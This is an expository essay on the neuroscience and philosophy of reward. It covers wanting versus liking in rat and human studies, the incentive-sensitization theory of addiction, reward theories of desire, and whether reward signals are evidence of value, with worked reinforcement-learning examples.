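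An experiment with two cues tests the κ model more directly. Rats learned that a first cue was followed by a second cue and then by sugar. In the model, κ multiplies only the reward that immediately follows a cue. If the sugar is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, raising κ from 1 to 2 doubles the pull of the second cue from 1 to 2, while the pull of the first stays at 0.9. Zhang and colleagues recorded from the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. Amphetamine, which raises dopamine, mainly increased the cells' firing to the second cue, and so did repeated amphetamine doses given a month earlier. The rats had also approached the sugar dish most often during this cue. These results fit the model well if firing in this region reflects wanting.

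### Rats that seek out a painful rod

The salt-deprived rats liked the salt once they got it. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, looked for wanting without liking. They used a laser to activate cells in rats' central amygdala, a region involved in both fear and reward. They put each rat in a chamber with a metal rod that gave a mild but painful shock when touched, and turned the laser on whenever the rat was within two centimetres of the rod.

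Control rats, whose cells did not respond to the laser, touched the rod once or twice and then stayed away. Many kicked bedding over it, as rats do with threatening objects. The stimulated rats kept coming back. In 20-minute sessions, they took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They sniffed the rod closely, and about two thirds nibbled it.

When Warlow and colleagues blocked the way with a barrier, all five stimulated rats they tested climbed over it to reach the rod, about five times per session. In another chamber with no rod, stimulated rats poked their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied the shocks, over 300% more than they did for a sound from their home cage. On a day without the laser, the rats lost most of their interest in the rod and began to bury it.

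Warlow and colleagues call this perhaps the strongest demonstration so far of wanting in the complete absence of liking. But they did not measure liking of the rod directly. The rats might have felt less pain during the stimulation, although they flinched at each shock just as the controls did. In a different test, where rats could not avoid a shock to their feet, the same stimulation made them more fearful. Stimulation that numbed pain or made it pleasant would be unlikely to do that.

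Enjoyment of the laser does not seem to explain why the rats approached the rod, because only seven of 29 rats worked for the laser on its own, and the laser did not make rats seek out a similar rod that gave no shocks. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment and found a larger effect, with stimulated rats receiving about 14 shocks per session and controls 1.75. They got the same result when the laser affected only amygdala cells with D1 dopamine receptors.

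This time, though, about 60% of the stimulated rats worked for the laser alone. Among rats whose amygdala cells were all light-sensitive, those that worked for the laser touched the rod 16.9 times per session, and those that didn't touched it 14.5 times. Neither this difference nor a similar one in the D1 rats was statistically significant, but the groups that ignored the laser were small, with seven rats in the first comparison and four in the second. A pleasant laser might therefore add to the rod's attraction, but it is unlikely to explain most of it, since rats that would not work for the laser still took many shocks.

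It's also unclear whether the rats wanted to be shocked. They hovered over the rod and sometimes held back a paw, as if to avoid touching it. Warlow and colleagues suggest that the rod itself had become fascinating, and that the rats got shocked because they couldn't leave it alone.

### Wanting that grows with drug use

Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed their incentive-sensitization theory of addiction in 1993. It builds on the finding that dopamine produces wanting but not liking. In some people, repeated drug use strengthens dopamine reactions to the drug and its cues, and this sensitization can last for years after they quit. Cues such as a place where they used to take the drug then trigger bursts of intense wanting, even if they enjoy the drug no more than before. In the κ model, their κ for drugs would stay above 1.

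Because sensitization doesn't depend on recent doses, the theory explains why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended, which Redish's learning model did not explain well. The theory also allows for the fact that most people who try addictive drugs don't become addicted. Robinson and Berridge cite estimates that 25–40% of people who try heroin and under 4% of patients who receive opioids for pain become addicted.

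Robinson and Berridge say their theory requires only that wanting a drug grow more than liking it. Some critics thought the theory required drugs to become less pleasant, and objected that there is little evidence for this. Robinson and Berridge accept some blame for the confusion because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking in decline. A ten-year study of drinkers supports their position. Those who developed an alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking stayed high and stable.

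A more serious problem is that some brain scans suggest weaker, not stronger, dopamine signalling in addicted people. Robinson and Berridge answer that heavy drug use can temporarily hide sensitization, and that a hospital scanner is very different from the places where people take drugs. For example, smokers who work as flight attendants tend to crave cigarettes near the end of a long flight, when they will soon be able to smoke. Animal experiments support both points. But these explanations also make it hard to count any single negative scan against the theory, so the most informative studies would test people in realistic settings, weeks after they stop taking the drug.

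Opioids such as heroin are the hardest case. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026), Robinson and Berridge discuss a study in which heroin gave long-term users a euphoric high with no measurable increase in dopamine. This result supports their claim that pleasure doesn't need dopamine, but it is a problem for their theory because the dopamine system is supposed to become sensitized to the drug.

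They reply that the users in that study and a similar one were taking methadone and were scanned 24 hours after their last dose, when tolerance could have hidden any sensitization. In people who were not dependent on opioids, morphine changed the scan measure of dopamine by 8–9%, but the method is so insensitive that this could reflect an almost fivefold increase in dopamine. Another opioid, remifentanil, also raised dopamine in healthy volunteers, whereas a study of a third, alfentanil, found contrary evidence. The human evidence is too limited and contradictory to settle the matter. The case for including opioids rests more on animal experiments and on scans showing that heroin cues activate users' reward systems.

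Critics also point out that both people and rats prefer heroin at home and cocaine in more stimulating places. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility ('liking') and decision utility ('wanting')* argues that this rules out any model in which all drugs are rewarding through a single mechanism. Robinson and Berridge accept the finding, but reply that where people like to take a drug doesn't explain why a minority become compulsive users. Heroin and cocaine could be rewarding for different reasons and still sensitize the same system.

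### What people report

People can rate how much they want something separately from how much they like it. In several studies that Robinson and Berridge review, reducing people's dopamine activity lowered their ratings of how much they wanted rewards, including drugs, but not of how much they liked them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine cells, gave normal pleasure ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes, even when apathetic about getting them. These patients resemble the rats without dopamine, though their losses are less severe.

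Without medication, these patients are less likely than other people to develop addictions. But some drugs for the disease directly stimulate dopamine receptors, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, such as to gamble, shop or binge on food. This is good evidence that dopamine stimulation can cause wanting, but it doesn't show that the patients dislike what they pursue, since they might enjoy gambling, for example.

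A smaller group of patients provides better evidence about liking. They crave L-dopa, a medicine that the brain turns into dopamine, and take far more than their doctors prescribe. Some visit several neurologists to get extra prescriptions. Yet they don't like the medicine more than other patients do. Among them, those whose brain scans showed a larger release of dopamine after L-dopa said they wanted the medicine more, but not that they liked it more.

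People may even want things without noticing. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons gave them nothing, and the dose had no detectable effect on their hearts, but they kept choosing the cocaine button. Many insisted they had sampled the two buttons equally. Opioid users likewise worked for a dose of morphine they described as a placebo. The drugs may have caused a pleasure too faint for people to report, but if so, it was also too faint for them to know which button they preferred.

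Researchers have also implanted electrodes in a few patients and let them stimulate their own brains by pressing a button, much as Olds and Milner did with rats. In an unpublished manuscript, *Liking versus Wanting*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers describes cases from 1972 and 1986 in which patients pressed the button almost continually, sometimes doing nothing else. Researchers first hailed this as the discovery of the brain's pleasure centre.

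Later reviewers, including Berridge, disagreed. They argued that the patients showed little sign of enjoyment and didn't say that the stimulation felt pleasant. The patients reported various physical sensations, and above all an urge to press the button again. This would be a case of wanting without liking, but it is based on a later reading of a few old case reports. Robert Heath, who ran the earlier experiments, called his 1972 report *Pleasure and Brain Activity in Man*. Since the people who saw the patients disagree with later reviewers about what the patients felt, these cases are weaker evidence than the Parkinson's studies.

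### Do wanting and liking usually go together?

Most of these separations between wanting and liking required a toxin, a laser, an electrode, a drug or a disease. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) argues that motivation and emotion normally belong to one system. He defines a reward as anything an animal will work for. In his account, motivation is the state of working for an anticipated reward, and emotion is the state that follows when the reward arrives or fails to arrive. Evolution has given us perhaps 100 unlearned rewards and punishers, such as sweet tastes and pain, and the same genes and brain systems define each of them for both motivation and emotion.

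This fits the salt experiment, where wanting and liking changed together when the body's needs changed. It also makes evolutionary sense, since an animal that wanted things regardless of whether it liked them would waste a lot of effort. The hotspots for liking also lie inside larger circuits that produce wanting. The shock rod is harder for Rolls's account to explain. If a reward is anything an animal will work for, the rod was a reward for the rats that climbed a barrier to reach it, although their reactions to each shock suggest that they didn't enjoy it. Rolls could reply that a laser in the amygdala breaks the normal connection between wanting and liking.

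Some evidence suggests smaller mismatches in ordinary animals and people. Robinson and Berridge report that rats find a cue more attractive when it leads to a reward half the time than when it always does, so a cue can attract more than the expected reward justifies. In another experiment, people saw happy or angry faces flashed too briefly to notice. The faces changed how much people wanted a drink, but people noticed no change in how they felt. Neither experiment shows people or animals pursuing something they dislike. Wanting and liking can clearly separate, but there is no good estimate of how often they do in healthy animals or people.

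### Is this wanting a desire?

When you long for a holiday, you usually see something good about it. Carruthers argues that Berridge's "wanting" is a different kind of state, closer to a goal or an intention. His example is playing solitaire during a day of writing. He tells himself that this game is the last, finishes it, and starts another, although he is bored, doesn't expect to enjoy winning, and wouldn't mind going back to work. He suggests that the brain can adopt a goal without first imagining the result and finding it appealing.

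Carruthers argues that such wanting is not just a habit. A habit produces a familiar series of movements, but an addicted person who can't inject a drug will find another way to take it, and becomes distressed if every way fails. He also distinguishes this wanting from the urge to run from a bear, which prompts immediate action rather than a long plan. He later dropped the manuscript because a reviewer noticed how much it overlapped with Richard Holton and Berridge's chapter "Addiction between Compulsion and Choice" (2013), and he recommends citing that chapter instead.

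The rats that climbed a barrier to reach the shock rod seem to have had a goal. But their interest collapsed when the laser stopped, and in Nguyen and Berridge's experiment it returned the next day when the laser came back on. Ordinary intentions are more stable. Incentive salience may create and renew a goal, which then guides planning.

If wanting is closer to an intention than to a prediction, wanting something you don't like need not be a mistake. Zhang and colleagues likewise separate a cue's pull from the animal's prediction of how good the reward will be, and in their model κ changes only the pull. If they are right, an addicted person could accurately predict that the next dose will be disappointing and still want it intensely.

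## Does the reward signal settle what is desired, or only predict it?

It is unclear whether someone really desires a drug if they want it intensely but correctly predict that it will disappoint. Timothy Schroeder proposed a way to decide such cases in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). Their reward theory holds that an animal's desires consist in how its brain is set up to produce reward signals, so those signals could hardly misrepresent what it desires. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) agrees that desires are states of the reward system, but identifies them with the system's predictions, which can be false.

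### A man who turns on radios

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. Warren Quinn's counterexample is a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He has the disposition, but it seems wrong to say that he desires radios to be on. There also seem to be desires without the disposition, such as the desire never to have been born, which no action could bring about. Behme, reviewing Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire*, suggests that a defender of the standard theory could call these wishes rather than desires, but that reply doesn't answer Quinn's example.

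Arpaly and Schroeder ask what in the brain causes the familiar effects of desire, chiefly action. They conclude that it is the reward system, which in mammals centres on the midbrain dopamine neurons. On their view, to desire something for its own sake is to "constitute" it as a reward, and a reward is anything that triggers reward learning. For something to be constituted as a reward, the brain must be able to represent it, in perception or thought, and must be organised so that this representation contributes to the reward signal.

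Their example is Juan, a beginner dancing with a more experienced partner. He steps back as she steps forward, and she smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, the smile was a reward, and Juan desired it. He probably desired it as an instance of something he desires for its own sake, such as her approval.

Juan has this desire even when he is asleep. Pober compares such a desire to a light bulb, which is still there when it is off. The desire can't be the burst of dopamine. In Schultz's trained monkeys, the expected juice no longer set off a burst, but nobody would conclude that the monkeys had stopped desiring juice.

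On the reward theory of desire, Quinn's man does not want radios to be on, because turning them on triggers no reward learning in him. Pober mentions a harder version, in which the man's reward system does respond to turning on radios but nothing else about him changes. The theory seems to imply that this man wants radios to be on, although he still sees no point in turning them on. It also implies that a creature unable to act or feel could have desires if it could represent things and learn from reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that this is hard to accept. Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, welcomes this kind of result because it makes desires in computer programs more plausible.

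Leonard Katz, who reviewed Schroeder's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects to the step from reward to desire. In everyday speech, a reward is something you want and get for work or merit, but in psychology it is whatever reinforces behaviour. A theory of learning might fully explain reinforcement without identifying what anyone desires.

Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that their argument depends on what the reward system causes, not on the word "reward". They claim that the system does everything desires do. Another review, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *In Praise of Desire*, questions this claim too. Rats without dopamine starve unless someone feeds them, which shows that desires need the dopamine system to produce action. But some desires, such as those that come from judging what would be best, might still originate outside that system.

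### What a reward signal could not get wrong

Pober describes the reward system as tracking both received reward, which is how much reward the animal is getting now, and expected reward, which is how much it is about to get. These correspond roughly to r and V in the learning rule. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the way the system produces received reward.

Schroeder holds, like Dretske, that a system represents something only if it can also misrepresent it. Pober explains that received reward can't misrepresent how much reward an animal is getting, because it determines that amount. Similarly, the final bid at an auction determines what a painting sells for, so it can't be wrong about the price, though a valuer's earlier estimate can be.

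On this theory, only expectations can be wrong about reward. If the mouse expects cheese and none comes, its expectation was false. If cheese comes and r is 1, the cheese was worth 1, and there is no further fact about its reward for r to misrepresent. When saccharin triggers the reward signal by tasting like sugar, the brain may falsely represent sugar on the tongue, but that mistake comes before the reward, and the amount of reward is still whatever the animal receives.

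Whether saccharin gives an animal what it desires depends on what its desire is for. Schroeder treats the desire for food as a desire for a means, because food is more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a full one, and he thinks desires for things in themselves are stable. On his account, the animal desires bodily balance, such as a steady level of blood sugar, for its own sake, and this desire is unconscious and located in the hypothalamus.

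Katz objects that a hungry child who reaches for a roll surely wants the roll for its own sake, not only as a means to bodily balance. He thinks Schroeder has stretched a plausible account of what certain brain states do for the body into an account of what the child wants. If Katz is right, a child who wants something sweet and gets a calorie-free sweetener has got what it wanted, whereas Schroeder's account implies that it has not got what it ultimately desires. The objection is convincing, but Schroeder could answer it without giving up the reward theory, by allowing desires for things in themselves to grow and fade with appetite.

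### Frog legs and a Milky Way

Pober tests the theory on two imaginary people. Marge has never eaten frog legs, and the thought of them disgusts her. She tries them at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host, loves the taste, and orders them on later occasions. Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child. He buys one as an adult, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet.

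With 1 for a rewarding food and 0 for an unrewarding one, the cases look like this:

| | Expected reward | Received reward | Prediction error | Reward theory | Pober's revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marge | 0 | 1 | +1 | She desired frog legs all along | She did not desire them before she tried them |
| Homer | 1 | 0 | −1 | He had not desired a Milky Way since childhood | He desired one when he bought it |

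Most people would probably side with the revision. Homer's mouth was watering, and it sounds wrong to tell him that he never desired the bar. Pober admits that Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that perhaps Marge had always desired food that tastes like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. On this reply, Homer desired a certain taste and falsely believed that a Milky Way would still provide it. These descriptions could be true, since people often don't know exactly what they desire, but they leave out the desires that Marge and Homer would ordinarily say they had.

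Pober instead proposes that to desire something is to expect, through the reward system, that it will be rewarding. On this view, a monkey desires juice if its reward system responds to signs that juice is coming. The expectation need not be a belief. Arpaly and Schroeder themselves distinguish what people believe they will enjoy from their gut-level expectations, and only the latter reflect the reward system's predictions. So if Marge's reward system had responded to the smell of the frog legs as it does to the smell of chicken, she would have desired them on Pober's theory too, even while she was sure she would hate them.

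The salt-deprived rats, which approached the salt lever before they had ever enjoyed salt, are a harder case for Pober. Their received reward on tasting the salt would have been high, but the reward they had learned to expect was still negative. Pober describes a reward system in which information from inside the body is used to calculate received reward but not expected reward. The original theory therefore correctly implies that these rats desired salt, while the revision implies that they did not. Pober could fix this by letting bodily needs change expected reward directly, but then expected reward could no longer be just the V of the learning rule.

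### Trying comes before getting

Pober's main argument is about timing and doesn't depend on intuitions about Marge and Homer. Desires normally make us try to get things, and we have to try before we succeed. When a trained monkey sees the light, its expected reward rises before it reaches for the lever. Its received reward can't rise until the juice arrives, after it has reached. So the state that moves the monkey must be a rise in expected reward.

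Philosophers call a desire "occurrent" when it is active in this way and "standing" when it is in the background. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory is about standing desires, so they could accept everything Pober says about the moment of action. Pober replies that an occurrent desire is a standing desire that has become active. If we should understand the occurrent desire in terms of expected reward, we should understand the standing desire that way too.

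The argument shows that expected reward is what directly moves the monkey, but its conclusion about standing desires is less secure. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that a standing desire for juice causes the action indirectly, through learning. Because the monkey was organised to find juice rewarding, earlier juice raised the value of the light, and that value now makes the monkey reach. This reply is coherent, but it implies that what directly drives the monkey is not a desire, which is awkward for a theory meant to identify what causes action.

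In Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will* (2019), Haas avoids the dispute by proposing to replace the concept of desire with reward and value. We could then say that frog legs had a high reward and a low value for Marge, and that the Milky Way had a low reward and a high value for Homer, without asking which of them "really" desired anything.

Haas also thinks that the brain has at least three decision systems (hardwired, habitual and deliberative), which estimate value separately. The system whose estimate seems most reliable takes control, even if another system favours a different action. Haas uses this to explain a case from Donald Davidson, who describes how he lay in bed and judged it better to stay there, but got up to brush his teeth anyway. On Haas's account, his habit system took control because brushing had been worthwhile so many times before. If Haas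 is right, Pober's theory needs to specify which system's expectation is the desire.

### Can a desire be a prediction?

Arpaly and Schroeder considered identifying desires with expected reward but rejected the idea because predictions, unlike desires, can be true or false. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit". A belief should fit the world, so if you believe it is sunny and see rain, you should change the belief. If you desire sunshine and see rain, your desire isn't false, and you would change the weather if you could.

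Pober answers with the philosopher Bence Nanay's distinction between what a mental state represents and how we use it. You can both believe and desire that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. Both states represent the same thing, and the same weather would make that representation true. But if clouds appear, you should revise the belief, whereas you should use a weather machine, if you have one, to satisfy the desire. Pober concludes that a desire can have the content of a prediction as long as we don't treat it as we treat predictive beliefs.

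This works for the weather, but the reward system's prediction has a different content. Homer desired to eat a Milky Way, and he satisfied that desire. His reward system predicted that the bar would be rewarding, which was false. So one state seems to have separate conditions for being satisfied and for being true, and in Homer's case only the first was met. His brain also treats the false prediction much as it would a false belief, because the negative prediction error lowers his expectation for next time.

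Pober could accept this and say that a desire both aims at getting something and predicts how rewarding it will be. Homer's desire would then have been mistaken in a clear sense, even though he got what he wanted. The original theory attributes the same mistake to Homer's expectations rather than his desire. On both theories, his reward system got something wrong, but they differ on whether to call the mistaken state a desire.

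### How much to blame an addict

In one of Arpaly and Schroeder's examples, someone leaves infant children in a freezing car overnight in order to take cocaine. We would blame this person, but probably less than someone who did the same to watch a football match. This difference is hard for Arpaly and Schroeder to explain, because on their theory of responsibility we deserve blame for what our desires reveal about us, and an addict who puts cocaine before the children seems to desire it more than their safety.

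They reply that the addict's desire is weaker than it looks. Drugs make the reward system predict more reward than it receives, which adds motivation out of proportion to the desire. Noggle (2016), in *Addiction, Compulsion, and Persistent Temptation*, quotes Schroeder's conclusion that insofar as addiction moves people, it does so through "forces other than desires".

In Redish's model of addiction, the difference could be large. The food and the drug in the earlier example had the same ordinary reward, but the value of the drug's cue kept growing. If ordinary received reward measures desire, the animal desires the drug and the food equally, and the drug attracts it more only because the predicted reward keeps growing. If expected reward measures desire, the animal desires the drug more than ten times as much as the food after 100 trials.

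The argument for reduced blame fails on Pober's theory because the inflated expectation is the desire itself, and none of the motivation comes from anything else. The person in the car example would desire cocaine as strongly as their behaviour suggests. Pober adds that there are probably other reasons to excuse addicts.

Pober's objection assumes that addiction inflates expected reward. Pober takes the evidence from Berridge and Robinson, and acknowledges translating their findings into terms they don't use. If Berridge and Robinson are right that how strongly a reward motivates someone is separate from any prediction of how good it will be, the addict's extra motivation comes from neither received nor expected reward. Arpaly and Schroeder, like Pober, could then still say that something other than desire moves the addict.

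Arpaly and Schroeder also argue that habit, more than desire, drives addictive behaviour, and Pober's revision doesn't affect that argument. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives separate reasons to doubt it. People can often overcome a tic once they notice it, but noticing an addiction does little to weaken it, and we don't usually forgive cruelty just because it is habitual. The reviewer also sees no evidence that addicts' cravings are out of proportion to their desires. The cravings may reflect very strong desires, and addicts may deserve some excuse because such desires overwhelm their self-control.

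Noggle offers another explanation of why addiction can seem compulsive. Normally, the motivation to do something disastrous disappears as soon as we see that it would be disastrous. A man about to check a petrol tank by the light of a match is no longer tempted once he realises what he is doing. Noggle suggests that in some addicts the motivation persists and wears down their resistance. In studies of addicted pilots and doctors who would lose their jobs if they failed a drug test, 80–90% stayed off drugs, but the rest did not. We could excuse addicts on the basis of this persistence without deciding whether the motivation is a desire.

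### What the rat with the electrode desires

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for brain stimulation seems to desire something. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, though, it can desire only what its brain can represent, and a rat has no sense that detects a current in its brain. It can represent the lever, but it doesn't desire lever pressing for its own sake, since it hardly presses when the current is off. So the theory seems to imply that the rat doesn't desire anything it is working for.

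This is hard to believe, but Arpaly and Schroeder could treat the rat like the addict and say that a force other than desire moves it. The rat's reward system would not be misrepresenting anything either. The reward it receives is high by definition, and it correctly predicts that pressing the lever will bring more.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different view, held by the philosopher Carolyn Morillo, that desires are episodes of pleasure and pleasure is the release of dopamine. On that view, a current that releases dopamine gives the rat pleasure and a desire at the same time. But the rats that still liked sugar after losing their dopamine are strong evidence against equating dopamine with pleasure.

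Pober's revision implies that the rat has a desire, because its reward system responds to the lever as a sign of something rewarding, but it is less clear what the rat desires. Pober suggests that a desire may get its object as a keyhole gets its shape, from what fits it. The current fits, but so does whatever normally excites the same cells, such as food. If the rat desires the current, it gets what it desires and its prediction is true. If it desires food, its prediction is false every time it presses the lever. The revision alone doesn't determine which the rat desires, just as Dretske could not settle what the bacteria's magnets indicate.

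*On the neural computation of utility* asks how current from a thick wire in a rat's brain could produce a signal that means anything to the rat, and what natural signal it imitates. The rat treats the stimulation much as it would treat scarce food, or a heated nest box in the cold. If the current imitates the signal for a resource like these, the rat's brain may falsely represent that the resource is present.

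Schroeder's account of bodily balance seemed implausible for the child and the roll, but it gives a more specific answer here. He locates representations of bodily balance in the lateral hypothalamus, one of the places where electrodes have their strongest effects. A current there might activate the state that normally represents the body as returning to balance. While a starving rat pressed the lever, its brain would then falsely represent its needs as being met. This false representation would be an input to the reward system, so received reward would still not misrepresent itself. When experimenters use light to make only the dopamine cells fire, they bypass this input, and on Schroeder's theory there may be no false representation.

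## Is reward evidence of value, as perception is evidence of the world?

Philosophers who explain representation in terms of function can find a mistake even in a dopamine burst that an experimenter triggers with light, because other cells respond to it as a sign that an estimate needs correcting. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx goes further and argues that reward signals are evidence about value, much as light on the retina is evidence about distance, so they can mislead an animal as an optical illusion does.

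### Senders and receivers

Dretske held that a fuel gauge can be wrong because its function is to indicate how much petrol is in the tank. The philosopher Ruth Millikan also considers what uses the signal. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, explain her theory in terms of two cooperating devices, a sender that produces a signal and a receiver that acts on it. Each has a "proper function", an effect that helped earlier devices of its kind to persist or spread. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals to reproduce. Learning can create proper functions too, as when a trained rat keeps pressing a lever because earlier presses brought food.

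A receiver's success can depend on something it cannot detect. For example, the parts of a mouse's brain that control eating have to find food with energy in it, but at the first bite they can't detect the energy and can only respond to a signal from the tongue. If they do better with this signal than without it, that must be because the signal usually goes with energy. On Millikan's theory, energy in the food is therefore the signal's truth condition. The signal also has a directive side, which is what it is supposed to make the receiver do (here, to keep eating). When the mouse tastes saccharin, the signal occurs without the energy, so it is false.

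Egan's point that a mechanism computes the same function in any environment still holds here, since the mouse's tongue and brain work the same way with sugar and saccharin. But the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that representing things correctly explains success and misrepresenting them explains failure. People with delusions, for example, have trouble in life partly because they are so wrong about the world. The false signal likewise explains why the mouse keeps eating something that doesn't nourish it.

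### A signal about an estimate

Shea (2012), in *Reward prediction error signals are meta-representational*, argues that a prediction error represents another representation. A 2014 blog post about the paper, with the same title, illustrates this with a price tag. Remarking that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer describes only the tag, but remarking that the price is lower than last week is a metarepresentation because it is about what the tag represents. Shea counts a signal as metarepresentational if its correctness depends partly on the content of another representation. A brain signal can meet this test even if the animal has no concept of representation.

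In the second trial of the cheese example, the mouse valued the tone at 0.5 and the cheese was worth 1, so δ was 0.5. On Shea's reading, this signal both represents the mouse's estimate as 0.5 lower than the reward it just received and instructs the brain to raise the estimate in proportion.

So whether a drug or an electrode makes δ false depends on whether it changes δ directly or changes r. Suppose a mouse values a lever at 1, and pressing it brings a reward of 1. If a drug adds 0.2 directly to δ, as in Redish's model, δ falsely represents the estimate as 0.2 too low. If an electrode instead raises r to 1.2, the reward the brain registers is 0.2 more than the estimate, so δ is correct. Any mistake must then lie in r, and Shea's argument about prediction errors doesn't establish what r represents.

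A correct prediction error can also make an estimate worse. If cheese follows the tone half the time, the best estimate is 0.5. With that estimate, δ is still +0.5 when cheese comes and −0.5 when it doesn't, so updating on either moves the estimate away from 0.5. If δ meant "your estimate of the average is wrong", it would be false each time. Shea's wording avoids this problem because it describes δ as a comparison of the estimate with the current feedback, not with the true average.

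Shea also considers a less demanding alternative to this reading, and discusses the philosophers Joëlle Proust and Peter Carruthers on feelings such as uncertainty. Proust holds that an animal can use such feelings to guide its behaviour without representing its own mental states. Someone could similarly hold that δ is only about the world. It would represent that the cheese was better than usual, which is a claim about cheese and past meals and involves no estimate.

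The simpler reading, that the signal means "better than usual", works less well when the estimate doesn't match the animal's past. Suppose every meal so far has been worth 1, but an injury has lowered the mouse's stored estimate to 0.5. The next meal is also worth 1, so δ is 0.5. On the simpler reading the signal is false, because this meal was the same as all the others. Yet responding to it helps the mouse, since it raises an estimate that was too low. Shea's reading makes the signal true and explains why it helps. The artificial dopamine bursts that undid blocking suggest that other parts of the brain receive this signal and use it to correct what the animal has learned, which counts against the objection that δ is just a step in a calculation and isn't about the estimate.

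### One quantity with two jobs

An ordinary reinforcement learning program uses the reward r both as a teaching signal, to update its estimates, and as the quantity to maximize. De Font-Reaulx asks what could serve both purposes in a person. A teaching signal should be simple and innate so that learning can start, but much of what people aim at seems to be neither.

One answer, which de Font-Reaulx calls nativism, is that reward consists of innate signals from things like high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm. Everything else, such as a $20 bill, gets its value by predicting these signals. This fits the learning rule well, but it implies that we care about science and love only as ways to get more of the innate signals, and that the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. Yet people regard behaviour like compulsive scrolling as a problem, and can sometimes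 resist it when they think about it. A nativist could reply that they disapprove of it only because they expect it to have unpleasant results, but that doesn't seem to be what most people mean.

Another answer is that reward is the achievement of goals we have acquired, such as proving a famous conjecture or seeing our children flourish. This is closer to how people usually explain their actions. But a mathematical proof plays a very different role in the mind from a mouthful of sugar. We also presumably acquire such goals by learning, and learning already needs something to aim at, which the goals were supposed to provide. We could stop the regress by supposing that some goals are innate, but then we would need to explain how the acquired goals developed from them without being mere means to them.

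According to evidentialism, De Font-Reaulx's own answer, simple and innate reward signals teach the mind, but the mind aims at basic value, a hidden quantity for which the signals are evidence. When you see a tree, light from it produces a signal on your retina, which your brain uses to represent how far away the tree is. Just as that representation is about the distance and not your retina, a value representation is about basic value and not the reward signal that updated it. The reward theory of desire has no such further quantity that a reward signal could misrepresent.

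McCormack (2023) describes "perceptualism", the view that a desire to do something represents doing it as good in some respect, much as perception represents the world. In *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx looks instead for something that gives rise to desires as perception gives rise to beliefs. On this picture, the reward signal plays that role.

Evidentialism can also explain how we change our desires without receiving any reward. In de Font-Reaulx's example, you want a doughnut, read that it has 600 calories, and want it less. Under the simple learning rule, your desire would weaken only after you ate the doughnut and felt bad. If value is something you estimate, any relevant information can change the estimate. Someone who knew that a reward signal came from a button could also treat it as misleading evidence, though people and other agents may not do this in practice.

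### Learning about something hidden

De Font-Reaulx's model adds a hidden parameter, θ (theta), which determines the basic value of anything that could happen. If an agent in state s takes action a and ends up in state s′, the basic value is u_θ(s, a, s′). The agent never observes θ. It receives an observation o, such as a reward signal, and the probability of each observation depends on both θ and what happened. An ideal agent would give each possible θ a probability, update these probabilities with Bayes' rule after every observation, and pursue the highest expected basic value.

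An animal need not do anything so elaborate. It can use the ordinary learning rule with o in place of r:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[o + γV(s′) − V(s)]

These estimates will still converge on the true long-term basic value if the signal is unbiased:

E[o | s, a, s′, θ*] = u_θ*(s, a, s′)

Here θ* is the true value of θ, and E is the average over all occasions when the same thing happens. The result also depends on some technical assumptions, such as a separate estimate for each state. Standard reinforcement learning is the special case in which the signal always equals the basic value.

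Suppose a berry has a basic value of 1, but the signal is 1.4 half the time and 0.6 the other half. Every signal is wrong by 0.4, but the errors cancel. If the learning rate gradually shrinks, the animal's estimate will settle at 1.

Learning fails if the errors don't cancel out. De Font-Reaulx's example is an agent for which healthy eating has basic value, but whose signal tracks sugar. Suppose a wholesome food has a basic value of 1 and a sweet decoy has a basic value of 0.1, but both produce a signal of 1. With a learning rate of 0.5 and nothing further to expect after the meal, the estimate for the decoy changes like this:

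| Meal | Estimate before | δ | Estimate after | Overestimate of basic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.775 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.999 | 0.899 |

The wholesome food's estimate goes through the same numbers, but it approaches the correct value. For the decoy, δ shrinks towards 0 while the overestimate approaches 0.9. Eating the decoy more often doesn't correct the overestimate, because each meal produces another signal of 1. In Redish's model of addiction, a prediction error that never went away kept pushing the value up. Here the prediction error disappears, as it does when learning succeeds, so nothing in the learning rule shows that the estimate is wrong.

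An animal with these estimates would be indifferent between the two foods. If it ate them equally often, it would get an average basic value of 0.55 per meal instead of 1. If the decoy were slightly sweeter and produced a signal of 1.1, the animal would learn to prefer it and get only 0.1 per meal.

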